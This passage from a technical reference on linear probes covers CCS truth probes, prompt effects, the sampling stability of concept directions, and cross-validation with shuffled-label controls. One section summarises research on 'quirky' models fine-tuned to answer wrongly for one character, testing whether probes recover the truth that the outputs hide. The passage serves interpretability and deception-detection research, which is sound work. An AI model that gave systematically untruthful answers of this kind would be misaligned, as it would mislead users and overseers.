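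Laurito and colleagues also found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had. They report that Alice's stated opinion influenced only a few CCS probes in Mistral. The average accuracy was 56%, so many runs may have found neither her opinion nor the sentiment. They couldn't replicate the experiment with her dislike of companies in any of the three models they tried.

That failed replication is some of the better evidence in favour of unsupervised probes. The prompt reduced the accuracy of the models' own answers about companies from 96% to 39% for Mistral and from 97% to 17% for Llama-3-8B. Yet most CCS probes on Mistral remained accurate, and the principal component classified every company question correctly. Laurito and colleagues suspect that Chinchilla represents Alice's opinion more prominently because it is much larger. If so, the problem may get worse with scale, but a comparison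 between one large model and a few small ones can't establish that.

### The influence of the prompt

The wording of the prompt can change the result even without a distracting feature. Farquhar and colleagues tested three prompts on questions from TruthfulQA. The first asked whether an answer was true. The second added an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, and the third presented this as an instruction to a Professor Smith. The unsupervised methods were more accurate on Chinchilla with the two longer prompts. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method for finding a model's knowledge shouldn't depend on such details, and that there is no principled way to choose the prompt.

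One could reply that the instructions might change what the model works out about each question, in which case the probe would only reflect the change. Laurito and colleagues repeated the test in Mistral with CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false statements, and their results make this reply less convincing:

| Method | Plain prompt | Literal instruction | Professor Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 81% | 81% |
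| Principal component | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |

A supervised probe recovered the answers equally well in all three cases. The instructions therefore seem to have made the answers more prominent in the activations without making more information available. Cluster normalisation changed these accuracies by at most one point, since there was no separate distraction to remove.

### Other speakers' beliefs

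Even a method that ignores random words and works across different prompts could find what some group of people believes instead of what is true. A language model has to predict what many kinds of people would write, so it may represent their beliefs as well as its own estimate of the truth. People who accept a statement usually reject its negation, so a feature for a particular group's beliefs also satisfies the CCS loss. Adding more rules of logic may not help, because a coherent speaker's beliefs can satisfy them too.

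Burns has argued that there should be only a few such features, so researchers could list them and identify the right one. The eigenproblem method suggests what such a list might look like. Schouten and Bloem applied it to statements that a city is, or is not, in a given country. The first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second depended on whether the city and country matched, regardless of "not", and the third on whether the statement contained "not".

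Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would stay short. They expect models to represent superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, because these help predict internet text. Neither side has counted such features in a real model. We can't tell from three readable directions in a dataset of simple city statements how many there would be in more varied text.

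Labels don't fully solve this problem either, because they record what the labelers believed. Where people are wrong or don't know the answer, a supervised probe may learn to predict human opinion rather than truth.

### Harmful and safe statements

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, applies CCS to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. It tests whether a CCS probe treats opposite statements consistently. Each example pairs a safe statement, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", with a harmful one, such as "Women are too emotional to lead". Adding "Yes" or "No" to each statement gives four texts. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probe's probabilities for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and q⁺ and q⁻ those for the harmful one.

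The first metric, polar consistency, is

½[(p⁺ − q⁻)² + (p⁻ − q⁺)²] × sign(p⁺ − q⁺) × sign(q⁻ − p⁻).

Polar consistency is close to zero when accepting the safe statement goes together with rejecting the harmful one, and negative when "Yes" and "No" lead to opposite preferences. The second metric, the contradiction index, is p⁺q⁺ + p⁻q⁻. It is high when the probe accepts or rejects both statements. For p⁺ = 0.92, p⁻ = 0.08, q⁺ = 0.11 and q⁻ = 0.89, polar consistency is about 0.001 and the contradiction index is 0.17.

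Neither metric is enough alone. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a polar consistency of zero, the best possible score, but a contradiction index of 0.5. A probe that strongly prefers harmful statements can score well on both metrics.

As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" in a dataset of 625 pairs in which one statement negates the other. In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.274 on average and the contradiction index by 0.322. The two measures differed by only 0.030 and 0.073 between pairs made with "not" and a mixture that also included rephrased pairs.

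This is good evidence that the probes do more than detect the word "not". About 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones contained it, so a probe that only detected "not" would be about 53% accurate. In the larger models, 28% of layers reached at least 75% accuracy on the two main datasets, compared with 1.6% in the smaller models.

But the experiment doesn't test for truth. Safe statements also tend to be kinder and more socially acceptable, and a probe for either property could give the same results. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models of 2026.

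### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen and colleagues directly tested whether probes follow the truth when a model's output doesn't. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets to produce 96 "quirky" models. Like those in EleutherAI's experiment, these models answer truthfully for "Alice" and make systematic errors for "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model answering for Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high.

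In the main test, the researchers again trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. They report how much of the gap between two AUROC scores each probe recovers. The lower score, 0.53, is for a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the upper, 0.87, is for one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. They also trained the unsupervised probes on examples from both characters, using labels only to choose between the two opposite labellings.

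| Probe on contrast pairs | Training examples | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Alice, easy | 75% |
| Mean difference | Alice, easy | 72% |
| CCS | Alice, easy | 54% |
| Principal component | Alice, easy | 54% |
| Principal component | Alice and Bob, all | 36% |
| CCS | Alice and Bob, all | 15% |

CCS learned something that carried over from truthful to untruthful prompts. The 54% of the gap that it recovered corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71. On the sentiment dataset it recovered 93%, as much as logistic regression. On average, though, probes trained with labels were clearly better, and the CCS loss again had no advantage over the principal component.

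Burns and colleagues intended CCS for a mixture of examples where the user doesn't know when the model is truthful. The last row is closest to that setting, and its AUROC was only about 0.58. This is probably because Bob's answers are consistent too, since he rejects the negation of any statement he accepts. With both characters in the data, a feature for the model's upcoming answer satisfies the loss as well as a feature for truth does. Training on Alice alone avoids much of this ambiguity, but it requires knowing in advance which prompts make the model truthful.

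## How far a direction changes with the sample

Two researchers who apply the same method to the same layer of the same model will still get different vectors if they collect different examples. For the mean difference, we can predict how much the vectors will differ from the distance between the class means, the variation within each class and the number of examples. Trained weights are harder to analyse and usually vary more. (The derivations and worked examples below are specific to this reference, apart from results credited to a paper.)

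### The sampling error of the mean difference

Let Δμ now stand for the true mean difference, the one an unlimited sample from the same source would give, and let S be its squared length. A sample with n examples per class gives the estimate Δμ + **e**, where **e** is the sampling error. If the examples are independent, the average of the n positive activations and the average of the n negative ones each have covariance Σ/n, so **e** has covariance 2Σ/n. The expected squared length of **e** is therefore 2T/n, where T is the trace of Σ, the total variance within a class over all d dimensions.

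In a high-dimensional space, a random error is usually almost perpendicular to Δμ. The estimate is then the long side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides have lengths √S and √(2T/n), and its expected cosine with the true direction is about

√(S/(S + 2T/n)).

The errors of two independent samples are also almost perpendicular to each other, so the expected cosine between their estimates is the square of this, S/(S + 2T/n). For T/S = 20, the formulas give:

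| Examples per class | Cosine with the true direction | Angle | Cosine between two independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.58 | 55° | 0.33 |
| 200 | 0.91 | 24° | 0.83 |
| 2,000 | 0.99 | 8° | 0.98 |

A cosine of c requires n = 2(T/S) × c²/(1 − c²) examples per class. For T/S = 20, a cosine of 0.9 requires about 171 examples per class, and 0.99 requires almost 2,000.

The approximation works best when the variance is spread over many directions. With 100 equally variable directions, the squared length of **e** has a standard deviation of 14% of its mean. If a single direction accounts for most of the variance, one sample may give a much better or worse estimate than the formula predicts. The error tends to point along the directions in which activations vary most, because its covariance is proportional to Σ. If the topic of a text strongly affects the activations, a mean difference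 from a small sample will probably point partly along directions that vary with topic.

Pairing the examples can reduce the error. Suppose each true statement has a false counterpart about the same city, and let K be the trace of the covariance, across pairs, between the true and false statements' activations. The expected squared error is then 2(T − K)/n instead of 2T/n. If K is 80% of T, 35 pairs are enough for a cosine of 0.9, compared with 171 unpaired examples per class. The gain comes from choosing matched examples, not from subtracting within pairs.

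### Split-half agreement

In practice, we don't know S. The squared length of the estimated mean difference overestimates S on average, because it includes the error. With T/S = 20 and 20 examples per class, its average is about three times S.

Split-half agreement avoids this problem. The researcher randomly divides the data into two halves with no examples in common, computes a direction from each, and takes the cosine between the two directions. The agreement, r, is the average of this cosine over many random divisions.

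This understates how good the direction from the full dataset is, because each half contains only half the examples. To correct for this, let N be the expected squared error of a half. Then r ≈ S/(S + N), so N/S = (1 − r)/r. The full dataset has half that squared error, N/2, so its expected cosine with the true direction is

√(S/(S + N/2)) = √(2r/(1 + r)).

| Split-half agreement r | Estimated cosine of the full-data direction with the true one |
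|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 |

Without the square root, 2r/(1 + r) is the expected cosine between directions computed from two independent samples, each the size of the full dataset. This is the Spearman–Brown correction, which dates from 1910.

The conversion assumes that the two halves have independent errors of the same expected size, that these errors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true direction, and that doubling the data halves the squared error. It becomes unreliable when r is small. An r of 0.01, which can easily arise by chance, converts to 0.14, and a negative r can't be converted.

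### Sentiment in three languages

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, a paper from September 2026, reports split-half agreement for sentiment directions in English, Hausa and Yoruba. Each language has 100 pairs of messages, with four pairs on each of 25 topics. One message in each pair is pleased and the other is annoyed. The researchers tested three Gemma 4 models and AfroLlama, mainly using activations at the final token.

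The researchers used ten topics to choose the layer with the highest agreement, excluding layers where the direction overlapped too much with sentence length. They then measured agreement on the other fifteen topics, randomly dividing them 100 times into one half with seven topics and another with eight. They kept each topic within one half because messages on the same topic may have similar errors, which would raise the agreement if both halves contained that topic. They also trained a logistic probe on the first ten topics at the same layer and tested it on the other fifteen.

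| Model | English: agreement, accuracy | Hausa: agreement, accuracy | Yoruba: agreement, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.85, 98% | 0.70, 77% | 0.10, 62.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.87, 100% | 0.76, 81% | 0.40, 68% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.80, 99% | 0.60, 81% | 0.19, 62.5% |
| AfroLlama | 0.74, 97% | 0.59, 87% | 0.33, 74% |

Higher agreement doesn't always come with higher accuracy. In Hausa, AfroLlama has the lowest agreement of the four models and the highest accuracy. In Yoruba, the smallest Gemma model has an agreement of 0.101, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.30, so the two halves may have had no direction in common. The probe still classified 62.5% of the messages correctly, with an interval of 54–72%.

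Suppose, for example, that activations vary independently in 500 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1, and the class means are 2 apart. The true direction classifies 84% of examples correctly. With 30 examples per class, the estimated mean difference has a squared error of about 2 × 500/30 ≈ 33, while the true difference has a squared length of 4. Directions from two independent samples then have a cosine of 0.11 with each other. Yet each has a cosine of 0.33 with the true direction and classifies about 63% of new examples correctly, because it contains a little of the true direction and its errors in the other 499 dimensions mostly cancel in the score.

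The agreement also gives a rough estimate of the data each language would need. For the smallest Gemma model, reaching a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction would take about 22 pairs in English, 54 in Hausa and 1,100 in Yoruba, if new pairs covered new topics at the same rate. The Yoruba figure is very uncertain, because the upper end of the interval for the agreement implies about 300 pairs and the lower end gives no finite number.

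The researchers divided the topics into selection and evaluation sets in twenty different ways. English had the highest agreement and Yoruba the lowest in all 77 comparisons that had a usable layer for every language. The agreement values were less stable than the ranking. For the smallest Gemma model in Yoruba, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.28. All twenty divisions used the same texts, so they aren't independent replications. The results also don't show why the languages rank in this order. Yoruba words take the most tokens, but the three languages also differ in other ways, including how much of each was in the models' training data.

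Sampling error also lowers the cosine between directions estimated from different kinds of data. If the true directions have a cosine of c, the expected cosine between the estimates is about c multiplied by a factor of √(2r/(1 + r)) for each dataset, where r is that dataset's agreement. In the E4B model, the agreement was 0.76 for texts that Hausa speakers wrote and 0.63 for machine translations from English. If both datasets had the same true direction, the estimates would therefore have a cosine of about 0.82. The observed cosine was 0.58, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.76. This suggests a true cosine of about 0.7, but the interval is too wide for a precise estimate.

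The same study compared mean differences with the weights of logistic probes trained on the same halves at the same layers. It used activations from the final token and activations averaged over all tokens, and 23 combinations of model, language and activation type had a usable layer. Mean differences agreed more closely between halves than probe weights did in all 23 combinations, and the 95% interval for the gap excluded zero in 17 of them.

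| Model and language (final token) | Mean difference | Logistic weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, English | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, English | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 12B, Hausa | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, Yoruba | 0.11 | −0.02 |

The comparison somewhat favours the mean difference, because the researchers chose each layer by how well the mean differences agreed there. They also used one fixed penalty for every probe, equal to λ = 1/n in the usual notation, where n is the total number of training examples. This penalty did worse than a tuned one in the RAPTOR experiments. A tuned penalty might have narrowed the gap here, but it probably wouldn't have closed it in cases like 0.61 against 0.15.

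### Why trained weights vary more

When there are more dimensions than examples, many weight vectors separate the training data, and the one training produces depends heavily on which examples were sampled. A good classifier also gives large weights to directions in which activations vary little within a class, which can magnify small sampling errors.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the concept contributes ±(1, 0) and a nuisance feature with variance 4 lies along (0.6, 0.8). If we add 1,000 coordinates unrelated to the concept, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and use 200 examples per class, the mean difference has an error of about 0.01 in each new coordinate. Computing the discriminant direction divides this error by the coordinate's variance, which is also 0.01, so the error grows to about 1. Over 1,000 coordinates, the total error has length about 32, while the correct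 discriminant vector has length only 6.4.

Adding λ to the variance before dividing limits the damage:

| λ | Cosine between two independent samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 88% |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 95% |
| 2.25 | 0.95 | 89% |
| ∞ (mean difference) | 0.97 | 78% |

(The table assumes that we know Σ exactly. Having to estimate it would add more error, especially at small λ.)

Without the penalty, two samples give almost perpendicular directions, although each direction classifies 88% of examples correctly. The large errors are in coordinates that barely vary, so they have little effect on the scores. A small penalty makes the direction both more stable and more accurate. Beyond a certain point, increasing the penalty makes the direction more stable but less accurate, because a heavily penalised probe can no longer cancel the nuisance feature.

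The idealised model of Gao and colleagues also gives a formula for stability. Let A be the length of the part of the learned weights that lies along the true direction, and B the length of the rest. The cosine with the true direction is A/√(A² + B²). If the errors of two independent samples are perpendicular, the cosine between their weights is about

A²/(A² + B²).

This is the formula for the mean difference, with A² in place of S and B² in place of 2T/n. If the true direction determined every label, a probe with A = B would be 75% accurate, and two such probes from independent samples would have a cosine of 0.5. With A = 2B, the accuracy would be 85% and the cosine 0.8. The labels in the model are partly random, which lowers these accuracies.

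In Gao and colleagues' model, accuracy and stability both increase with A/B, so for a given sample the λ that gives the most accurate probe also gives the most stable one, even though they describe λ as balancing the two. The conflict in the table above arises because activations vary more in some directions than in others, which their model leaves out. Real activations vary unequally too, so the λ that gives the most accurate probe may not give the most stable one.

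### Samples that overlap

Many stability tests compare samples that share most of their examples. The resulting vectors share many errors, so their cosine is high even if there is no concept direction to find.

If the labels are random, the true mean difference is zero. Suppose two estimates of it each use m examples per class and share k of those examples in each class. The cosine between them is then about k/m, because only the shared examples contribute to the expected dot product of their errors.

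| Comparison | Share of examples in common | Cosine for pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples, each missing a random 20% of the data | 80% | 0.80 |
| Two training sets in five-fold cross-validation | 75% | 0.75 |
| Two disjoint halves | 0% | 0 |

In the first row, each example has an 80% chance of being in the second sample, whether or not it is in the first. In the second row, each training set contains four of the five folds, and any two sets have three folds in common.

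If there is a real difference between the classes, and disjoint samples of the same size would have an agreement of r, overlapping ones have an expected cosine of

r + (1 − r)k/m.

Stability figures in different papers are hard to compare, but Gao and colleagues tested three methods on the same three models and six datasets, 18 settings in all. For every layer, they removed a random 20% of the training and validation data, estimated the direction again, and repeated this 20 times. They then averaged the absolute cosine between directions over all pairs of runs and all layers. The median over the 18 settings was 0.90 for RAPTOR, with a penalty retuned in every run, and 0.81 for logistic regression with a fixed penalty. RAPTOR was the more stable of the two in 15 settings. The mean difference was more stable than RAPTOR on average over layers, though at the most stable layer the medians for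 both rounded to 1.00.

The scores can be used to rank the methods, because every method had the same amount of overlap between samples, but that overlap also raises the scores. By the formula for mean differences, 0.90 would correspond to an agreement of roughly 0.5 between disjoint samples, and 0.81 to roughly 0.05. The formula is only approximate here because a trained probe doesn't weight all examples equally, so its cosine for pure noise may not be 0.80. Even so, a score of 0.81 in this test is weak evidence that a direction would reappear in new data.

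*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* measures how much probe directions differ across the training sets of five-fold cross-validation. Its examples are activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning. An activation counts as positive if inserting it into a run without such reasoning makes the model answer correctly. The researchers trained each of their 150 probes five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and chose the penalty by further cross-validation within the training data. For each probe, they report the lowest cosine between any two of its five versions.

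The median of these cosines was 0.99 for the mean differences in both models, compared with 0.82 for the probe weights in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B. By the formula above, these medians correspond to an agreement between disjoint samples of about 0.96 for the mean differences, and roughly 0.3 in LLaMA and 0.4 in Qwen for the probe weights. Typical agreement would be somewhat higher, since each cosine comes from the worst of ten pairs. The mean difference is more stable here, by a wider margin than the reported cosines suggest.

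A third kind of overlap occurs when researchers compare part of a dataset with the whole. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* does this for 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants, comparing mean differences from 15 to 150 pairs with the mean difference from all 500. In most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. With this overlap, even pure noise would give cosines of about √(100/500) ≈ 0.45 and √(150/500) ≈ 0.55.

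The overlap matters less here because the cosines are far above those values. A cosine of 0.90 with the 500-pair vector corresponds to about 0.87 with the true direction, and 0.95 corresponds to 0.93. The vectors tended to converge faster for behaviours that were easier to steer. The formula for the sampling error may explain this, since there is less error to average out when the differences within individual pairs point in similar directions.

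Samples can also share errors without sharing any exact text. In the three-language study, the researchers translated the original Hausa and Yoruba messages into English and back, and compared the directions from the two sets of messages. All 15 cosines were higher than the values predicted from split-half agreement for two independent samples with the same true direction. The back-translated messages probably kept many of the originals' quirks.

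### Adding random reference examples

In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Wenkmann and Garreau studied how concept activation vectors vary as the number of random pictures in the negative class, N, grows. They kept the concept pictures fixed because these are usually scarce, with an average of about 50 per concept in the widely used Broden collection, while random pictures are plentiful.

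They measured the vector's variability by adding up the variances of its coordinates. For penalised logistic regression, they proved that this total falls in proportion to 1/N when N, the number of random examples, is large, so ten times as many random examples reduce it by a factor of ten. The proof assumes that the vector converges to a limit, that random examples surround the average concept example in every direction, that extreme activations are sufficiently rare, and that the probe's constant term meets a technical condition. For the mean difference, the variability is the trace of the random examples' covariance divided by N.

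The experiments covered images, tables, text, and models that combine images and text. For each N from 10 to 300, Wenkmann and Garreau computed 50 vectors, repeated this ten times, and fitted a curve of the form a/N + b. If variability fell exactly as 1/N, b would be zero. In one layer of ResNet-50, the fits were:

| Method | Fitted variability | At N = 10 | At N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 7.24/N + 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
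| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that variability falls approximately as 1/N for every method, but in this layer that rate fits only the mean difference well. The support vector machine's variability falls by little more than a third while N grows thirtyfold, possibly because its training is itself random, and more examples may not remove that randomness. To get a stable vector, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the mean difference with as many random examples as resources allow.

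This advice covers only part of the error, because every run uses the same concept examples. If there are 50 of them and both classes have the same covariance, the squared error is T/50 + T/N, where N is the number of random examples. With T/S = 20 and N = 1,000, the directions from two runs with different random examples have a cosine of 0.99 with each other, but each has a cosine of only 0.84 with the true direction. An unlimited number of random examples would raise this to only 0.85. Getting closer requires more concept examples.

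Conclusions drawn from a vector can vary even when the vector itself is stable. Kim and colleagues compute a score from the vector, which is the share of pictures of a class, such as zebras, for which a small step along the vector makes the network more confident in that class. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of this score often stops falling as N grows. They suspect that the step has almost no effect for some pictures, so tiny changes in the vector can still flip the sign of the effect. They recommend averaging the score over several runs with fewer random examples each.

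### Stable directions that miss the concept

All these formulas measure how far the estimated direction is from the one an unlimited sample from the same source would give, which may differ from the concept's direction. In the earlier example where a nuisance feature had different averages in the two classes, split-half agreement would approach 1 as the sample grew, but the cosine with the concept's direction would stay near 0.96. If the imbalance were larger, split-half agreement could be just as high even with the estimated direction pointing mostly along the nuisance feature.

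Agreement between samples also can't show which method is better. In the original nuisance example, the mean difference and the discriminant direction are 34° apart, yet with enough data each method would give almost the same direction on every sample.

The three-language study has an extreme case of a stable direction that misses its concept. When the researchers averaged over all tokens and skipped the length check, the layer they would have selected for Yoruba in AfroLlama had an agreement of 0.943, but its "sentiment" direction was nearly parallel to a direction for sentence length (absolute cosine 0.997).

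## Cross-validation and comparison with chance

Cross-validation measures how well a method predicts the concept on examples it wasn't fitted to, whereas split-half agreement measures whether a direction reappears in new data. The resulting accuracy describes the method rather than any one vector. A small sample or a search over many layers can raise this accuracy well above 50% even if there is no concept direction to find.

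### What the score measures

In five-fold cross-validation, each of the five scores comes from a different vector. If a researcher then fits a probe to all the data and publishes its weights, none of those scores was measured on the published vector. Their average estimates how accurately a probe trained the same way on 80% of the data would classify new examples of the same kind.

The average gives little information about where the vector points. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation averages +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The second has nothing to do with truth and a standard deviation of only 0.01. In a sample of 50 statements per class, its two class means will typically differ by about 0.002 by chance. Adding λ to the variances, as in the ridge formula for the discriminant direction, then gives:

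| λ | Angle from the first axis | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74° | 95.2% |
| 0.0001 | 61° | 95.2% |
| 0.001 | 18° | 95.2% |
| 0.01 | 2° | 95.2% |

The direction turns by 72° with no visible change in accuracy, because the second coordinate varies too little to affect the scores. If the chance difference had the opposite sign, the direction at λ = 0 would be 149° away from the one in the table and equally accurate. Cross-validation can't distinguish these directions, so when several penalties tie, the tie-breaking rule determines the vector.

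Something similar happens with real activations. For city statements in Gemma-7B, Gao and colleagues report 98.8% accuracy at the best layer for both the tuned and the fixed penalty. When they repeatedly removed a fifth of the data, the average cosine between the resulting directions was 0.86 with the tuned penalty and 0.74 with the fixed one. (The cosines are averages over all layers, so the comparison is rough.)

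### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation keeps the choice of layer and penalty separate from the final test:

1. Put examples that share a topic, template, author or source into one group, and assign whole groups to folds.
2. Set one fold aside as the outer test set, and divide the remaining groups into inner folds.
3. For every combination of layer, token position and penalty, fit a probe on all but one inner fold and score it on that fold. Repeat for each inner fold. Compute the means and standard deviations for centring and scaling afresh for every fit, using only the examples in that fit.
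4. Take the combination with the best average inner score, refit it on all the data outside the test fold, and score it once on the test fold.
5. Repeat for every outer fold and average the scores.

Nested cross-validation with five outer folds, five inner folds, 32 layers and 20 penalties takes 16,000 inner fits. They all use stored activations, so the language model processes each text only once. The search may select different layers in different outer folds, in which case the final average measures the performance of the whole search. To get a single vector, the researcher runs the inner search once more on all the data.

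Information leaks from the test data if examples from one source end up in both training and test folds, because a probe can use features of that source. Suppose a dataset has 50 articles with ten sentences each, and every sentence has its article's label. If sentences are assigned to folds at random, a probe that only recognises the articles can score close to 100% and still do no better than chance on a new article.

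This leak can also lower the score. If every city appears in one true and one false statement, a probe that memorises "Paris" as true will misclassify the other Paris statement. That may explain why xRFM caught up with RAPTOR on CounterFact when Gao and colleagues kept all statements about a subject together. Average accuracy rose from 84.3% to 85.8% for RAPTOR and from 82.3% to 85.8% for the more flexible xRFM.

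Grouping only controls for the features that define the groups. In the three-language study of sentiment, *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, three authors per language each wrote about several topics, so keeping topics together still allowed the same author to appear in both the training and test data. The researchers couldn't test on new authors because their records of who wrote each text were incomplete.

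Computing the overall mean from all examples usually leaks little information about the test examples, since each one contributes only a small share of the mean. Centring the test examples on their own mean can matter more. If half of them are true, this puts the threshold close to the midpoint between the classes even when new texts have shifted every score, a correction that someone with a single new statement can't make.

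Steps that use labels leak the most information about the held-out examples. Suppose a researcher has 40 examples with 5,000 coordinates of pure noise, and keeps the ten coordinates that correlate best with the labels. If the researcher cross-validates only after this selection, the probe will typically score above 90%, although its accuracy on new data is 50%.

### Small test sets

Choosing the layer by its test score is probably the most tempting shortcut, and it is most misleading when the test set is small. On 40 independent test items, the accuracy of a probe that performs at chance (50%) has a standard deviation of √(0.25/40), or 7.9 percentage points. Such a probe will score 60% or more about 13% of the time.

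If a model has 32 layers and their probes are all useless and independent, the best of them will average about 66%. Probes at neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers this figure. If every pair of layers has the same correlation between their scores, the normal approximation gives:

| Correlation between layers | Average score of the best layer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
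| 0 | 66% | 4 points |
| 0.5 | 62% | 6 points |
| 0.9 | 55% | 8 points |
| 1 | 50% | 8 points |

Correlation between layers lowers the best layer's average accuracy but makes it less predictable, because all the layers can score high by chance at the same time. At a correlation of 0.9, the best layer still exceeds 66% about 8% of the time. With 400 test items, the standard deviation for one layer is 2.5 points and the best of 32 independent layers averages 55%.

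Items from the same group also provide less information than the same number of independent items. The three-language study tested its probes on 120 messages about 15 topics. If the correlation between errors on the same topic were 0.2, the 120 messages would provide only as much information as 50 independent ones, and the standard deviation of accuracy at chance would rise from 4.6 to 7.1 percentage points. The researchers accounted for this by resampling whole topics when computing confidence intervals for accuracy. They kept the layer and the trained probe fixed, so the intervals don't include variation from choosing the layer or training the probe.

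Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured the error of cross-validation for classifiers of brain images. Cross-validated accuracy was at least 10 points too high in 5% of cases and at least 10 points too low in another 5%. Varoquaux also ran a simulation with 100 examples from two normally distributed classes, tuned so that a support vector machine's accuracy was 75%. The cross-validated score differed from accuracy on 10,000 new examples by similar amounts. Binomial variation alone would give errors of about 7 points either way.

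Researchers often estimate this error from the spread of the scores across folds. The folds share most of their training data, so their scores aren't independent and the estimate is too small. In Varoquaux's simulations, the resulting error bars were at best 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. *Validating the Validation* (2019) adapted the simulation to AUROC and also found that the error bars were often too narrow.

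Varoquaux also tried many methods on data that contained no real effect. He took brain recordings of a person looking at faces and places, and reversed the labels in every second session so that the expected accuracy was 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. The best variant reached 57% with six sessions and 71% with four. Searching over layers carries the same risk of finding a high score by chance.

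### Shuffled labels

A permutation test measures how well the whole analysis does when the labels carry no information. The researcher shuffles the labels, reruns every step that uses them, including the choice of layer and penalty, and records the final score. After B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one)/(B + 1).

For example, if 3 of 99 shuffled runs score at least as high as the real run, p is 0.04. With B shuffles, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so a p below 0.05 requires at least 20 shuffles.

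If the researcher reports the best of 32 layers, they must also pick the best layer in each run with shuffled labels. The test then accounts for the search over layers, and the researcher doesn't need to estimate the correlation between them. Shuffling the labels only after choosing the layer would make the real result look better than it is.

The shuffle also has to preserve the structure of the data. If each city has a true and a false statement, the researcher can randomly swap the labels within each pair. If all sentences in an article share a label, the researcher should shuffle the labels between articles, so that sentences from the same article still share one.

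In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, inserted activations lead to the correct answer more often if they come from early in the step-by-step reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position and in the same fold, so position still helped predict the labels. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The difference was positive for all 50 probes at the paper's main layers.

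Some researchers use shuffled labels to measure the size of an effect. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses the average result of ten shuffles as its control. For predictions of numbers, it reports the share of the control's error that the real probe removes, so an error of 2 against a control error of 10 gives 0.8. Ten shuffles are too few for a significance test at the 5% level, since the smallest possible p-value is 1/11.

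A low p-value rules out luck and the search over settings as explanations for the score, but not a confound. If the positive examples are longer than the negative ones, shuffling the labels breaks their link to length as well as to the concept, so a probe that detects length will pass the test.

### Control tasks

When labels are fully shuffled, a probe can't learn a rule that applies to held-out examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a random task that does have such a rule, to measure how much a probe can memorise. They studied ELMo, an early language model, and probes that predict a word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same in every sentence. A probe can solve this task only by identifying the word and remembering its tag.

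They call the difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task selectivity. For the first layer of ELMo, they found:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear one could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising words. Dropout, a popular way to limit overfitting, didn't reliably help. Judging layers by selectivity rather than accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6%, but more selective, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may have been higher on the first layer because it makes words easier to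 identify.

For a truth direction, the control task could give each city a random label that applies to all statements about it. This only works if the same cities occur in the training and test data. With grouped folds, every test city is new, so the control accuracy is 50% by design. A control task therefore estimates how much memorisation might have contributed to an ungrouped score, while grouping prevents memorisation from contributing.

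Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model through prompts. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on parts of speech. This made it the least selective method by this measure, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels, but an activation that identifies the word already contains most of what the control task requires.

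High selectivity is not enough to show that the activations encode the intended property, since a probe that detects sentence length instead of sentiment could be just as selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline and takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the property.

### Untrained networks

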